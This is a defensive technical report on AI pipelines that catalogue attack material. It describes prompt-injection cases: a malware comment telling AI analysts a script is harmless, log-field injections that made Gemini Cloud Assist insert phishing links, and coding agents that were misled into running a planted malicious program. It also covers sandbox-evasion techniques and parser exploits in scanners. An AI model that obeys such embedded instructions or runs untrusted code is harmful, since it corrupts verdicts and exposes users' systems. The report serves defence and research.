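# Securing AI pipelines that read and catalogue attack payloads

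## What these pipelines read and why their input is hostile

An attack-cataloguing pipeline is a chain of programs that gathers hostile material, such as malware, phishing emails, server logs and prompts that misuse AI systems, and has a language model describe and label it. A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts what comes next in a text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and explain code. Security teams collect far more material than people can read, so they use these models to help. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, receives more than two million samples a day, and that even at large operations, analysts used to examine fewer than 1% of new files in depth.

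In this report, a sample is one collected item, such as a program file, post, paper, prompt or log entry. The payload is the text or code in an attack that is meant to make a model or a computer act for the attacker. The reader is the language model that reads a sample and reports on it, and its verdict is the label it gives, such as malicious, suspicious or benign. The catalogue is the database of samples, labels and summaries that the pipeline produces.

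Attackers wrote much of this material to manipulate models, and the reader is a model. The difficulty starts there.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. Many operators also add a guardrail, a filter that blocks inputs or outputs in forbidden categories. When the model or the guardrail declines a task and gives no verdict, the outcome is a refusal.

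Prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction although its operator supplied it only as data. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, and the two overlap. *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), separates them by what the attack works against. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. An injection therefore requires such instructions, so a role-play trick typed into a bare model is only a jailbreak. Text that makes a translation tool write harmless computer code is only an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules.

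Their notation is useful. Everything a model receives for one task is its context, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, in which the operator sets the task, u is the user's message, and d is data such as web pages, emails or the output of other tools. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as material. In a direct injection the attacker is the user and writes the hostile text x into u. In an indirect injection the attacker is an outsider whose x arrives inside d. Either way, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

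Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = True ],

where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE tests whether R achieves O against the operator's policy. The quantity is a probability because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. A reader that handled a sample correctly on Monday may fail on it on Tuesday.

### One channel for instructions and data

The model does not hold s, u and d in separate compartments, although the separate letters suggest it does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with databases. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by using parameterised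 queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as one.

A language model has no equivalent. The operator's instructions and the sample become a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may approve it.

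Developers train models to rank what they read by authority. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the operator's prompt ranks high, while retrieved documents, uploaded files and even text quoted inside a user's message carry no authority. But models learn this ranking in training and follow it with varying reliability, and no software enforces it. David C suspects that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that outsiders may always be able to mislead. The designer's job is then to limit what a misled model can do.

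### From collected file to catalogue entry

A pipeline collects samples, extracts text from them, classifies each one, summarises it, stores the result and serves it to people or other programs. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model to analyse samples, covers all six stages.

Users submit the files. A compiled program is usually too large and noisy for a model to read whole, so Quintero and colleagues extract the informative parts: its starting points, the outside functions it calls, summaries of selected functions, and strings (readable text inside the file). One call to Google's Gemini model turns this digest into a short analysis, and the pipeline issues a verdict. On 18 October 2025 they ran it on all 9,981 Apple program files that VirusTotal received for the first time that day. Code Insight labelled 164 of them malicious, while more than 70 conventional antivirus engines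 together flagged 67. VirusTotal keeps the results, and security teams can search them or have their own programs fetch them (VirusTotal, *VT Code Insight*, 2023).

An attacker's comment in a script does nothing when the script runs. It matters only once the pipeline's extraction stage copies it into a prompt. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a two-line comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, which declared the file harmless and not worth analysing. Fetterman, who works at Cisco's threat-research group Talos, later found the same comment word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four different actors. Talos had 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 across four malware families with text of this kind. That is a tiny number compared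 with two million files a day, but it includes only what Talos's searches were able to find.

Security-log assistants run through the same stages with less in between. A server records each request it receives, including fields the sender can fill with any text, such as the user agent, which normally identifies the browser. Later an analyst asks the assistant what happened. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to Google Cloud customers. The security firm's researchers sent a request to a mock victim's service with an injection in the user-agent field. An attacker needs no login to do this. The assistant read the raw log, took the injected text as an instruction and placed a phishing link in its summary. The interface hid the injected text unless the user expanded the details. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini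 Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Google responded by no longer showing clickable links in log summaries. That is a sensible fix to the output, but it does not change what the assistant reads.

Some catalogues consist entirely of text that attacks models. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates to make PICorpus, which holds 444,498 attack instructions. They had a language model label 8,663 of the records by technique and quote the words behind each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations occur verbatim in the records. Damianakis also labelled 300 records by hand, and the model's choices among six broad classes of technique scored 0.97 for agreement with those labels, where 1 is full agreement. A model can therefore read thousands of hostile prompts and still report on them accurately, though presumably few of the people who wrote these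 prompts were targeting a labelling model.

Other collectors start from the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searches Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) adds 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet. Once attacks are catalogued, the connector described on Filigran's *PromptIntel* page imports them into a threat-intelligence platform with the raw text of each prompt intact.

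### The attack arrives as evidence

Ordinary indirect injection takes some effort, because the attacker has to plant unwanted text on a web page or in an email and wait for somebody's assistant to fetch it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that with logs, delivery takes no extra effort, since the defender's own systems record whatever the attacker sends. A single request can carry both the intrusion attempt and text meant to persuade the log's reader to overlook it.

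Pipelines that collect jailbreaks go further and fetch the attacks themselves. Someone who posted a jailbreak for chatbot users may never have heard of the catalogue, but the pipeline still reads the jailbreak.

These pipelines therefore cannot use the most obvious defence, which is to drop every input that looks like an injection. An email assistant can do this and lose little, but a catalogue of injections would be left empty. When users asked in 2023 whether VirusTotal would filter out samples built to confuse Code Insight, VirusTotal said no, because its purpose is to scan everything. It had already seen many trial injections in the first days after the announcement. Talos seeks such samples out. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that finds AI-related malware through up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems.

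A filter can still mark a sample or send it down a different route, but it may miss some attacks, because a model can read text that a filter doesn't recognise. Fetterman argues that text aimed at an AI analyst must be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. That may well be true of the 84 samples, but it is too strong as a general claim. One of Damianakis and Psounis's six classes is obfuscation, in which attackers encode, translate, reword or split up an instruction that the model can still follow. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for much the same reason, since an attacker can always find another wording.

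### Mentioning a payload and using it

A document may use an injection phrase to attack a model or only mention it when discussing attacks. Documents that discuss attacks are common. When Google searched Common Crawl for well-known injection phrases, most of the hits were harmless, many of them research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Google therefore had Gemini judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the document's narrative or looked out of place, and then had people check the results.

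*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes training data for a detector, with 5,441 prompts labelled by the intent of the inserted text, wherever it appears in the prompt. One category, "hard negatives", contains benign prompts that use attack vocabulary, such as a question about overriding a default setting or a request to explain prompt injection.

A research paper may quote a jailbreak to analyse it. The right verdict on such a paper is benign, with a note that it contains a jailbreak, since otherwise the catalogue files security research under attacks. But the jailbreak can still work on the model reading the paper, because quotation marks are only more tokens and the model may follow the instructions inside them.

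A forum post that offers the same jailbreak for others to copy is harder to classify. The poster is helping people attack some chatbot, not the model reading the post, so the catalogue should record a live attack with a target elsewhere. The text is a jailbreak when someone types it into a bare chatbot, but it can also work as an injection once it sits in the reading model's data and competes with the operator's instruction to classify it.

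A paper might contain hidden text that tells AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. This is clearly use, like the CV trick, and a reader that summarises papers is similar enough to a reviewer to follow the instruction. White text is invisible on the page, but extraction can copy it, so the reader receives a sentence that a person checking the page never sees. An article about the practice might print the same sentence openly, which would be a mention.

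The same words can need different labels in different documents, so matching on words alone cannot assign the labels. A catalogue works better if it records separately whether a sample contains a payload and whom the payload addresses. Distinguishing payloads that are mentioned from those that are used does not protect the reader, because something has to read a payload to tell which it is. The pipeline therefore has to treat all three items as able to act on the reader.

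### What an attacker may want

The simplest goal is a false verdict, which FRUITSHELL's comment is meant to produce. Pandey and Bhujang include subtler versions, such as a summary that omits or downplays the attack, or advice that no action is necessary. All of these are possible even if the reader can do nothing but write its report. The best techniques Fetterman reports worked in only about 35% of test runs.

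An attacker may also settle for preventing a verdict. If the pipeline passes unread samples as harmless, this works as well as getting the sample misjudged. Text that provokes a refusal can stop the analysis, and Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns that inflexible guardrails let an adversary derail an investigation. Google also found a website that lured AI systems to a page of endless text, apparently to waste their resources or make them time out.

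If the AI model reading the input can do more than write text, an attacker may try to make it take an action. Gemini Cloud Assist had permission to query a customer's cloud assets, and Tenable describes how an attacker could have injected instructions to look for badly configured access rights and put the findings into a link. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) also describes log entries with instructions for an assistant to send out sensitive data, and malware samples with requests for it to regenerate the malicious code.

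The attacker's remaining goal is to corrupt the catalogue. The effects can last longest here, because other people and programs rely on what the pipeline stored. A wrong label misleads everyone who searches for it, and raw payload text can reach a second model that nobody set up to handle it. Searching the catalogue for injection attempts can miss the ones that succeeded. *Month of Google TI Search* (Rob_P, 2025), a post on Google's security forum, gives defenders a query for files that try to manipulate AI analysts. The query returns files whose stored AI analysis contains typical injection phrases and whose AI verdict is malicious, so it would miss a file whose injection produced a benign verdict.

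## How malware laboratories contain live samples

Malware analysts handled hostile files for decades before anyone gave such files to a language model. Anyone building a pipeline to read attack payloads should copy some of their laboratory routine. But that routine depends on a malicious program doing nothing until a processor runs it, and the same is not true of malicious text.

### One file's path through the laboratory

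Suppose a company finds an unknown program on an employee's computer and sends it to a laboratory. By custom, the sender locks the file in a compressed archive with a password that everyone in the field knows. The password doesn't need to be secret. Mail filters cannot see inside the archive and delete the file on the way, and nobody can start the program with a careless double click. (Analysts rewrite live web links in their notes for much the same reason.)

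The laboratory then computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact bytes, and stores the file under that hash. If the same file arrives again, the hash matches and the laboratory doesn't have to repeat the work. Hashes also let researchers specify exactly which samples they studied. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012), in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, surveyed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware, and only 11% listed their samples. However, a hash identifies bytes rather than behaviour, and some malware families change their code with every copy, so each copy gets a new hash. In a collection of 44,958 samples with distinct hashes, almost 80% belonged to a tenth of the families, according to one antivirus vendor's labels.

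In static inspection, the next step, analysts examine the file's code and text without running it. An attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in the inspecting program. Static inspection also reveals little when malware authors have compressed or encrypted their code so that it unpacks only when it runs, as they commonly do.

A malware laboratory runs each sample in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which untrusted code can run without reaching other systems. The usual sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Before the run, the operators save a snapshot of the machine in its clean state. They start the sample and record which files it writes, which settings it changes, which system functions it calls and what it sends over the network. Afterwards they discard the infected state and restore the snapshot, so the next sample starts on a clean machine.

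A laboratory has to run a sample long enough to observe its behaviour. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a laboratory system of the same name that caught 66 worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) in early 2006. At least nine of them took more than three minutes on average to infect the next machine, so a shorter run would have missed them spreading.

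A rootkit, which is malware that takes control of the operating system's core, can falsify what monitoring software inside that system reports. Rossow and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record its activity from a higher privilege level than the malware has, ideally from a place it cannot modify. Even then, the laboratory relies on the virtual machine to contain the malware. Kreibich and colleagues explicitly assume that malware cannot break out of it.

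### The network dilemma

Much malware does little without a network connection. A botnet, for example, is a group of infected machines (bots) that take orders from a command server. If the laboratory cuts the connection, the bot receives no orders and analysts see almost nothing. Leaving it open may involve the laboratory in real attacks, since the bot could send spam to strangers or help knock a website offline. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, 2012) adds that the dependence on outside servers makes runs hard to repeat, because the malware's behaviour depends on the state of those servers, which the laboratory cannot control.

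GQ is the most carefully described answer to this dilemma. Its operators ran it for six years as a "farm" of deliberately infected machines. All traffic from those machines goes through a gateway. For each new connection the gateway consults a separate containment server, which holds the policy for that machine and can choose among six treatments:

- forward the connection unchanged;
- limit its rate;
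- drop it;
- redirect it to a different destination;
- reflect it to a "sink", a server inside the farm that accepts whatever arrives;
- rewrite its contents on the way.

Whatever the policy, a filter in the gateway also caps the rate of connections.

On the first run, the operators send all outgoing traffic to the sink, where they can study what the sample was trying to do. Then they permit only the traffic that seems to fetch orders, as narrowly as they can. They might allow only web requests whose addresses follow a particular pattern, since a bot can also attack websites over ordinary web traffic. They rerun the sample and adjust the policy until only the connection to the command server is open. In one activity report, a bot from the Grum spam family worked normally and made 682 connections to its command server, while its 144,997 mail connections went to the sink, so its spam reached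 nobody.

The policy can still be wrong, as the team found in June 2009 while running bots from the Waledac family. The bots stopped working because the sink did not greet them the way Google's mail server does, so the team let a single harmless test message through to Gmail. Soon afterwards, the farm's machines appeared on a public blocklist as sources of spam. The bots' greeting to Google's server contained a telltale word, which Google recognised and passed on to the blocklist providers. After that, the team allowed no test messages and built a sink that fetches the real server's greeting and relays it to the bot.

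A year earlier, GQ's operators had run relay machines from the Storm botnet. Articles often stated that these relays did nothing malicious themselves, but the operators still sent all the relays' traffic, except for the command protocol, to the sink. There they found attempts to log in to other people's servers and plant malicious code in web pages. A policy based on the published accounts would have let those attacks through. The best argument for denying by default is that it also stops behaviour the analysts don't yet know about.

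GQ's method takes a lot of manual work, and the system could not automatically verify that a policy did what its author intended. The team behind Botlab, an earlier platform for studying spam, had concluded that safe containment was intractable and stopped analysing new samples. Kreibich and colleagues are more hopeful. A laboratory may fail to keep a sample working, but in their experience it can still guarantee that the sample harms nobody, as long as analysts can tell commands from attacks in its traffic. That seems right, since a laboratory can always tighten the policy, even if it then learns less from the sample.

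Common practice was looser. Rossow and colleagues, including Kreibich, judged that the experiments in 28 of the 36 papers they surveyed needed containment. Twenty of those papers did not describe any, though some may have left it out for lack of space. In six, the researchers had used containment, and in two they stated that they had chosen not to. As a minimum, the guidelines call for redirecting spam and infection attempts, suppressing floods of traffic, and describing the containment policy so that readers can judge its effect on the results. That effect can be large, because some spambots stop running when a local server accepts all their mail.

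### Malware that recognises the laboratory

When Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 samples with an internet connection, only 39.7% produced any network traffic. Some of the others were probably broken or no longer had working command servers, but a sample may also produce no traffic because it has detected the sandbox.

Malware can recognise a sandbox in many ways. A virtual machine has device drivers and settings that contain the product's name, and some instructions take longer on it than on real hardware. Monitoring software may visibly change the system functions it watches. An attacker can also learn the features of a particular laboratory by uploading a harmless-looking probe that reports back what it finds. In *SandPrint*, Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues (2016) submitted such a probe to 20 analysis services and received reports from 76 distinct sandboxes. Many of these presumably received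 the probe through automatic sample exchanges, so attackers can reach even a private sandbox. The researchers then trained a classifier that reliably distinguished sandboxes from normal systems.

Some laboratories run samples on real computers, or "bare metal", because some malware hides its malicious behaviour in virtual machines. GQ includes a set of small PCs on a remote-controlled power supply, and reinstalls Windows on each over the network in about six minutes. Kirat and Vigna cut the delay to four seconds in 2011 by restoring the machine's entire memory without a restart. They tried 42 samples from seven families known to hide their malicious behaviour in virtual or emulated machines, and all 42 showed it. Monitoring software on a real machine would reveal the laboratory to the malware, though, so analysts lose most of the detail that a virtual machine provides.

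*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) uses a real computer as a reference. The system runs each sample at the same time in four environments: a real computer, an ordinary virtual machine, a full software emulation, and a system that uses the processor's support for virtualisation. On the real computer, a small program starts the sample and then deletes itself. BareCloud records the sample's activity there by comparing the disk before and after the run and capturing traffic on the network cable. The disk is a remote copy, which the system recreates from a clean original after each run.

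If a sample is active on the real machine and quiet elsewhere, it is probably evading analysis. To measure the difference, BareCloud arranges each run's lasting changes in levels: the kind of object (a file, a network address), its name, the operation on it and the operation's details. At each level it computes the share of entries that two runs have in common, and the average of these shares is their similarity, Sim. This makes sense because a simple count of shared changes could hide the important ones. Two runs that alter the same hundred files look almost identical even if only one of them contacted a server. With levels, the missing network activity shows up at the top, while a randomly chosen file name affects the score much less. The deviation of a sample is then

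D = √[ (1/n) · Σ (1 − Sim(P_r, P_i))² ],

where P_r is the behaviour on the real machine, P_i the behaviour in environment i, and n the number of environments compared. D runs from 0 (no difference) to 1.

The team first tested this on 111 samples they had confirmed by hand as evasive and 119 that were not. With a threshold of D = 0.84, every sample BareCloud flagged was evasive, but it found only 40.2% of the evasive ones. They then applied the same threshold to 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013, and BareCloud flagged 5,835. Of these, 2,530 made no lasting change in any of the three other environments, so a laboratory that owned all three would still have seen nothing. Nobody knows which samples in the larger set were evasive, but if the threshold performed as it had in the first test, it missed more than half of them. The larger set was also selected in a way that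 favours certain patterns of activity, so 5,835 is a poor guide to how common evasion was.

Even on real hardware, malware can detect a sandbox, because a clean snapshot suggests that nobody uses the machine. A computer used for a year has a browsing history, a full event log and leftover settings, which a sandbox loses whenever it returns to its snapshot. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) measured 44 such signs of wear on 270 real users' machines and on sandboxes belonging to 16 services. On average, the real machines held about 28,000 visited web addresses and 151 recent address lookups, compared with 14 and four in the sandboxes.

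The researchers used these data to train a set of simple decision trees, small enough for a malware author to copy into a program as a series of if-else rules. The trees correctly classified 92.86% of 98 machines that were not in the training data, half of them sandboxes. They misclassified two sandboxes as real machines and five real machines as sandboxes. The researchers deliberately biased the trees toward the second kind of error, because an attacker loses more by running malware in a laboratory than by sparing one victim. Just over half of the sandbox records came from one search engine's crawlers, which had followed a link to the probe and run it. Similar machines therefore probably appeared in both the training and the test data, which inflates the measured accuracy.

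A laboratory can fill in a few of these signs by hand, as BareCloud's designers had already done with browser history, documents and saved logins, but this doesn't help much. When Miramirkhani and colleagues removed the most useful sign, retrained the trees and repeated this 20 times, accuracy was still above 90%. The signs also have to agree with one another. When a model estimated computers' ages from their wear, its mean squared error was about six times as high on sandboxes as on real machines (4.45 against 0.75), because the sandboxes had high reported ages but showed little wear. Miramirkhani and colleagues suggest either copying a real person's machine, although the copy raises privacy problems and goes out of date, or ageing a new one by simulating months of use, but they test neither method.

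CAPE, an open-source sandbox under continuous development, counters evasion more directly. While a sample runs, CAPE scans it with YARA rules, patterns that match known pieces of code. When a rule matches an evasion check, CAPE can set breakpoints in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and changes what it does next. According to CAPE's documentation, this can force the sample past timing traps and checks for monitoring. Since 2021, developers have been able to write these bypasses as YARA rules. CAPE also has countermeasures against programs that avoid the functions a sandbox usually watches by calling the core of the operating system directly.

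This spares the laboratory from building a perfect imitation of a used computer, but somebody has to understand a trick before writing a rule against it, and a new trick may work until then. Malware that evades CAPE also evades the tools that rely on its records, such as capa, a program that lists what a piece of malware can do. In *Dynamic capa*, Elhamer, Ballenthin and colleagues (2024) extended capa from static inspection to CAPE's reports. This helps with samples that hide their code until they run, but capa can't use those reports to list behaviour that the sample never showed.

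### Which practices work for a reader

Disposable environments also work well for AI pipelines. For a reader, the clean snapshot is a fresh context that contains only the operator's instructions. The pipeline gives the reader one sample, collects the answer and discards the context. Reading does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so nothing of the sample stays in the model, and creating a fresh context takes far less time than GQ's six minutes. Putting fifty forum posts into one call to save money loses this benefit, because it is like running fifty samples in the same virtual machine. The benefit is also lost if the reader keeps notes between calls or reads its own earlier summaries, because a payload can survive the reset in that text.

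Network limits are easier to apply in an AI pipeline than in a malware laboratory. A bot reveals little without its server, which gives a laboratory reason to allow some network access, but the text of a jailbreak or an injection is usually all in the sample. The model that reads it can therefore work with no connection except the one that carries its answer, and a separate program can fetch any further material the sample points to. The answer still needs control, since the phishing link in the Gemini Cloud Assist attack reached its victim inside an ordinary summary.

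Comparison across environments is useful but weaker for AI models. A team can give one sample to several models and investigate any disagreement. But BareCloud had a reference machine on which tricks for detecting virtual machines do not work, and no model is immune to text in this way. If a payload misleads every model, the verdicts agree and the comparison reveals no problem. Kirat and colleagues make the same objection to earlier systems that compared only virtual and emulated machines.

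Disguising the laboratory as an ordinary user's machine makes little sense for an AI pipeline that reads malware. The disguise is meant for evasive malware, which stays inactive under analysis and attacks elsewhere. FRUITSHELL's comment works only under analysis, so a more convincing disguise would not make it less effective.

The advice to record from a higher level of privilege is hard to follow in a pipeline where the model that reads the payload also writes the report. This is like asking an infected computer whether it is infected. BareCloud instead collects its evidence from outside the running machine, using the disk and network traffic. A pipeline designer can recover part of that separation by keeping evidence the model did not produce, such as the original bytes, the results of ordinary text searches and a log of every action the model attempted.

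Malware analysts can use static inspection to study a program without running it, but a model has no equally safe way to inspect a text, because reading the text exposes the model to any instructions in it. Conventional computers also have a protection that models lack. A processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable, and the hardware then blocks any attempt to run bytes from it. An operator can put a sample between markers that label it as data, but nothing stops the model if it follows an instruction between them. Attackers have bypassed non-executable memory, mainly by stringing together fragments of code already in the program. They needed this workaround because the hardware enforces the rule, whereas an injection can address the model directly.

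## When the analysis tool is attacked by what it inspects

Static inspection can expose a laboratory to attack even though the sample never runs, because the inspecting program has to process bytes that the attacker chose. If the program mishandles them, the attacker can take it over and use whatever access it has.

### Why reading a file can be dangerous

A program that opens a file needs a parser, code that works out the file's structure from its raw bytes. Many formats include figures such as the length of each part. If a parser copies as many bytes as the file specifies into a fixed amount of memory without checking that they fit, it can overwrite whatever lies beyond. The overwritten memory may include the address of the code that the processor will run next, which lets the attacker choose that code.

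Security scanners are unusually exposed to attack. Malware can hide in almost any kind of file, so a scanner needs many parsers, along with unpackers for compressed files. Stevens (2018), in *Windows Defender's Sandbox*, points out that so much code means many potential bugs, and that Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, runs it with high privileges. Defender needs these privileges to inspect the whole system. Scanners also run automatically when a file arrives, so an attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into opening it.

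### A decompiler that ran the attachment

FireEye sold monitoring appliances that companies installed where their internal network meets the internet. The appliance received a copy of the traffic, extracted any files, such as email attachments and downloads, and checked them for malware. Ormandy (2015), of Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, describes how he and Natalie Silvanovich took over one by sending a file through the traffic it monitored.

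The appliance ran suspicious files in virtual machines and also inspected them statically, with a separate helper program for each file type. One helper, the open-source decompiler JODE, turned the compiled code in Java archives back into something close to its source. FireEye's software then searched the result for patterns typical of malware.

Malware authors often scramble the text inside their programs, so such a search finds little. JODE could unscramble the text by executing part of the sample's own code. It ran that code in a small interpreter, which Ormandy calls a simple Java virtual machine, but the interpreter did not isolate the code as a laboratory's virtual machine does. JODE chose which part to run by whether it looked like unscrambling code, so Ormandy and Silvanovich built a file that only appeared to contain scrambled text. JODE ran their code, which could then run any command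 on the appliance.

The commands ran under the account of the file-processing service, which could already read sensitive network data. Another simple step gave the researchers complete control of the machine, but Ormandy left out the details because FireEye had asked for more time to fix that part. With that control, an attacker could read employees' email and passwords and, in some configurations, alter the traffic. The attack worked without the recipient opening the email. Ormandy adds that it might have spread from one appliance to another, because the devices typically had an internet connection for updates and management.

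FireEye sent customers temporary protections within hours and fixed the original flaw within two days, but four of its product lines had been vulnerable in their default configuration. Its appliance had virtual machines for running hostile files, yet the researchers' code ran outside them, in the stage that was only supposed to read the file. Anyone who assembles a pipeline from existing tools should check how each one produces its output, because an option that makes the output more informative may run part of the sample.

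### Antivirus engines and a simple text tool

Three years earlier, Ormandy had found similar weaknesses in an ordinary antivirus product. *Sophail* describes memory errors in how Sophos Antivirus handled Visual Basic programs, two archive formats and encrypted PDFs. The PDF parser reserved five bytes for a decryption key but let the document determine how many bytes to copy. The scanner could not ask a user for a password, so this code could only open PDFs with a blank one, and Ormandy doubts that it had ever decrypted a file. Even so, the flaw was enough for a working attack on a Mac that began when an email arrived. A pipeline should leave out parsers for formats nobody needs, because they add risk without any benefit.

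The Sophos scanner checked files as programs read and wrote them, and it ran with full privileges and no sandbox. This undermined the protections of other software. Web browsers, for example, often process pages in their own sandbox, but once a browser saved part of a malicious page to disk, the scanner read it outside that sandbox. Sophos also loaded one of its own modules into every Windows process at a fixed address. Windows normally places code at unpredictable addresses so that attackers cannot easily find the code fragments they want to string together, but the Sophos module provided fragments at a known address.

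Sophos engineers confirmed the flaws within days of receiving Ormandy's draft in September 2012. But they told him they lacked the resources to fix everything in one release and did not expect to resolve one problem until early 2013. A pipeline that uses a vendor's parser relies on that vendor to repair flaws quickly.

In May 2017 Ormandy and Silvanovich found a comparable flaw, CVE-2017-0290, in the scanning engine that Defender shares with several other Microsoft products. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), the engine contained an interpreter that evaluated anything resembling JavaScript, with high privileges and no sandbox. The interpreter treated a value as text without checking its type, which let a malicious script corrupt the engine's memory. As with Sophos, an email could trigger the flaw without being opened.

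Project Zero's report, reproduced in Exploit-DB's *Microsoft Security Essentials / SCEP (Microsoft Windows 8/8.1/10 / Windows Server)* (2017), adds that the engine handled dozens of obscure archive formats and unpacked archives nested to any depth. The researchers therefore saw no practical way to catch an attack on the network before it reached the engine. A filter in front of the engine would have had to unpack the same archives, and its parsers could have had flaws too.

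Microsoft released a fix two days after the discovery. At the time, Microsoft (2017) had no information that anyone had publicly used the flaw to attack customers. Researchers carried out all the takeovers described so far, so these cases do not show how often criminals attack scanners. But a pipeline that deliberately collects attacks is at greater risk than an ordinary office computer, because it will eventually fetch a file built to exploit a parser, even if the file was meant for a different tool.

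Even very simple tools can have this problem. The Linux command "strings" prints the readable text in a file, and many analysts run it on unknown programs as a first step. Zalewski (2014), in *vulnerabilities in libbfd (CVE-2014-beats-me)*, warned that the standard Linux version tried to recognise the format of an executable file so that it could extract text only from certain sections. It did this with libbfd, a shared library that parses several dozen formats, although the analysts assume that it just scans for runs of printable characters. Zalewski ran a fuzzer, which feeds a tool large numbers of altered files to see which ones crash it, and quickly found crashes that looked exploitable. In one of them, the tool tried to use a memory address taken directly from the file.

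Zalewski demonstrated a crash but not a takeover. He also noted an option that seems to make "strings" skip the library and scan the whole file, and suggested that Linux distributors make it the default. Clifton (2014) replied that the example no longer crashed the tool but agreed that libbfd still had vulnerabilities. Frysinger (2014), a Gentoo Linux developer, called any security-sensitive use of the library "a terrible terrible idea" and expected such flaws to continue because parsing these formats involves so many lengths and addresses. His warning matters for AI pipelines because they often extract strings from a program before a model sees it, as VirusTotal does for Code Insight. Safeguards in the model can't stop an attacker from targeting that extraction step with a malformed file.

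### Parsing in a process with few privileges

Few vendors can expect to remove every bug from dozens of parsers, but they can limit what an attacker gains by exploiting a bug. In October 2018 Microsoft announced that Defender could run its riskiest work in a sandbox, and said that no other complete antivirus product could do so.

Microsoft divided the program into two processes. The privileged process keeps its access to the whole system. A separate content process, with very few rights, scans untrusted data and unpacks archives, requesting the data piece by piece from the privileged process. Letting the content process open files directly would often have required significant extra privileges, so Microsoft decided against it. Both processes can read the malware signatures, most of which are in files that neither can change while running. Windows also prevents the content process from loading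 code that lacks a trusted digital signature and from starting new scans by itself.

Defender keeps one hazardous task, disinfecting files, in the privileged process. To disinfect a file, Defender tries to restore it to its state before the infection, which means rewriting it. Microsoft gave the content process, which reads hostile data, no permission to rewrite files, because an attacker who controlled that process could then alter programs on the machine.

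With this design, a flaw like the one from 2017 would give an attacker control of a process that can do very little, instead of the whole computer. The attacker would need another flaw to escape it. Escaping is still possible, though Microsoft says it is much harder on recent versions of Windows. The privileged process also still has to handle whatever the content process sends it.

The sandbox also does not guarantee a correct verdict. An attacker who controls the content process could presumably make it report the malicious file as clean, and might also interfere with later files if the same process scans them. Microsoft's 2018 announcement listed possible improvements that would reduce the risk to later files, such as spreading the work randomly over several content processes and replacing them more often. Frequent replacement would make these processes more like the disposable virtual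 machines used in malware laboratories.

Splitting the program also slows it down, because every exchange between the two processes takes time and other programs wait while Defender checks files. Administrators should check that the sandbox is on. Microsoft's current documentation still explains how to enable it with a system-wide setting and a restart. If it is off, Defender scans content inside the privileged process, as it did before 2018.

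### Agents that ran the program under review

A language model that can run commands gives attackers a way in that doesn't require a parser bug. The AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire*, which the policy research group released on 8 July 2026, demonstrates this with coding agents, in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf attacked these agents on a task that companies advertise them for, checking open-source libraries for security problems.

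They tested the following combinations:

| Product | Versions | Models | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | auto-mode |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | auto-review |

In both modes, an AI classifier decides which commands can run without a person's approval. The modes are a compromise between letting the agent do anything and asking the user about every step. The Hacker News reports that users must turn them on. Apart from that, the researchers used both products as installed, without plugins or special configuration files.

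Milanov and Khlaaf added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They also planted files that made the program look harmless, and documentation that presented it as part of the project's routine security checks. Then they asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent read the documentation, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. Nothing in the library's own code used the program, so it would not have run if the agent had only read the files.

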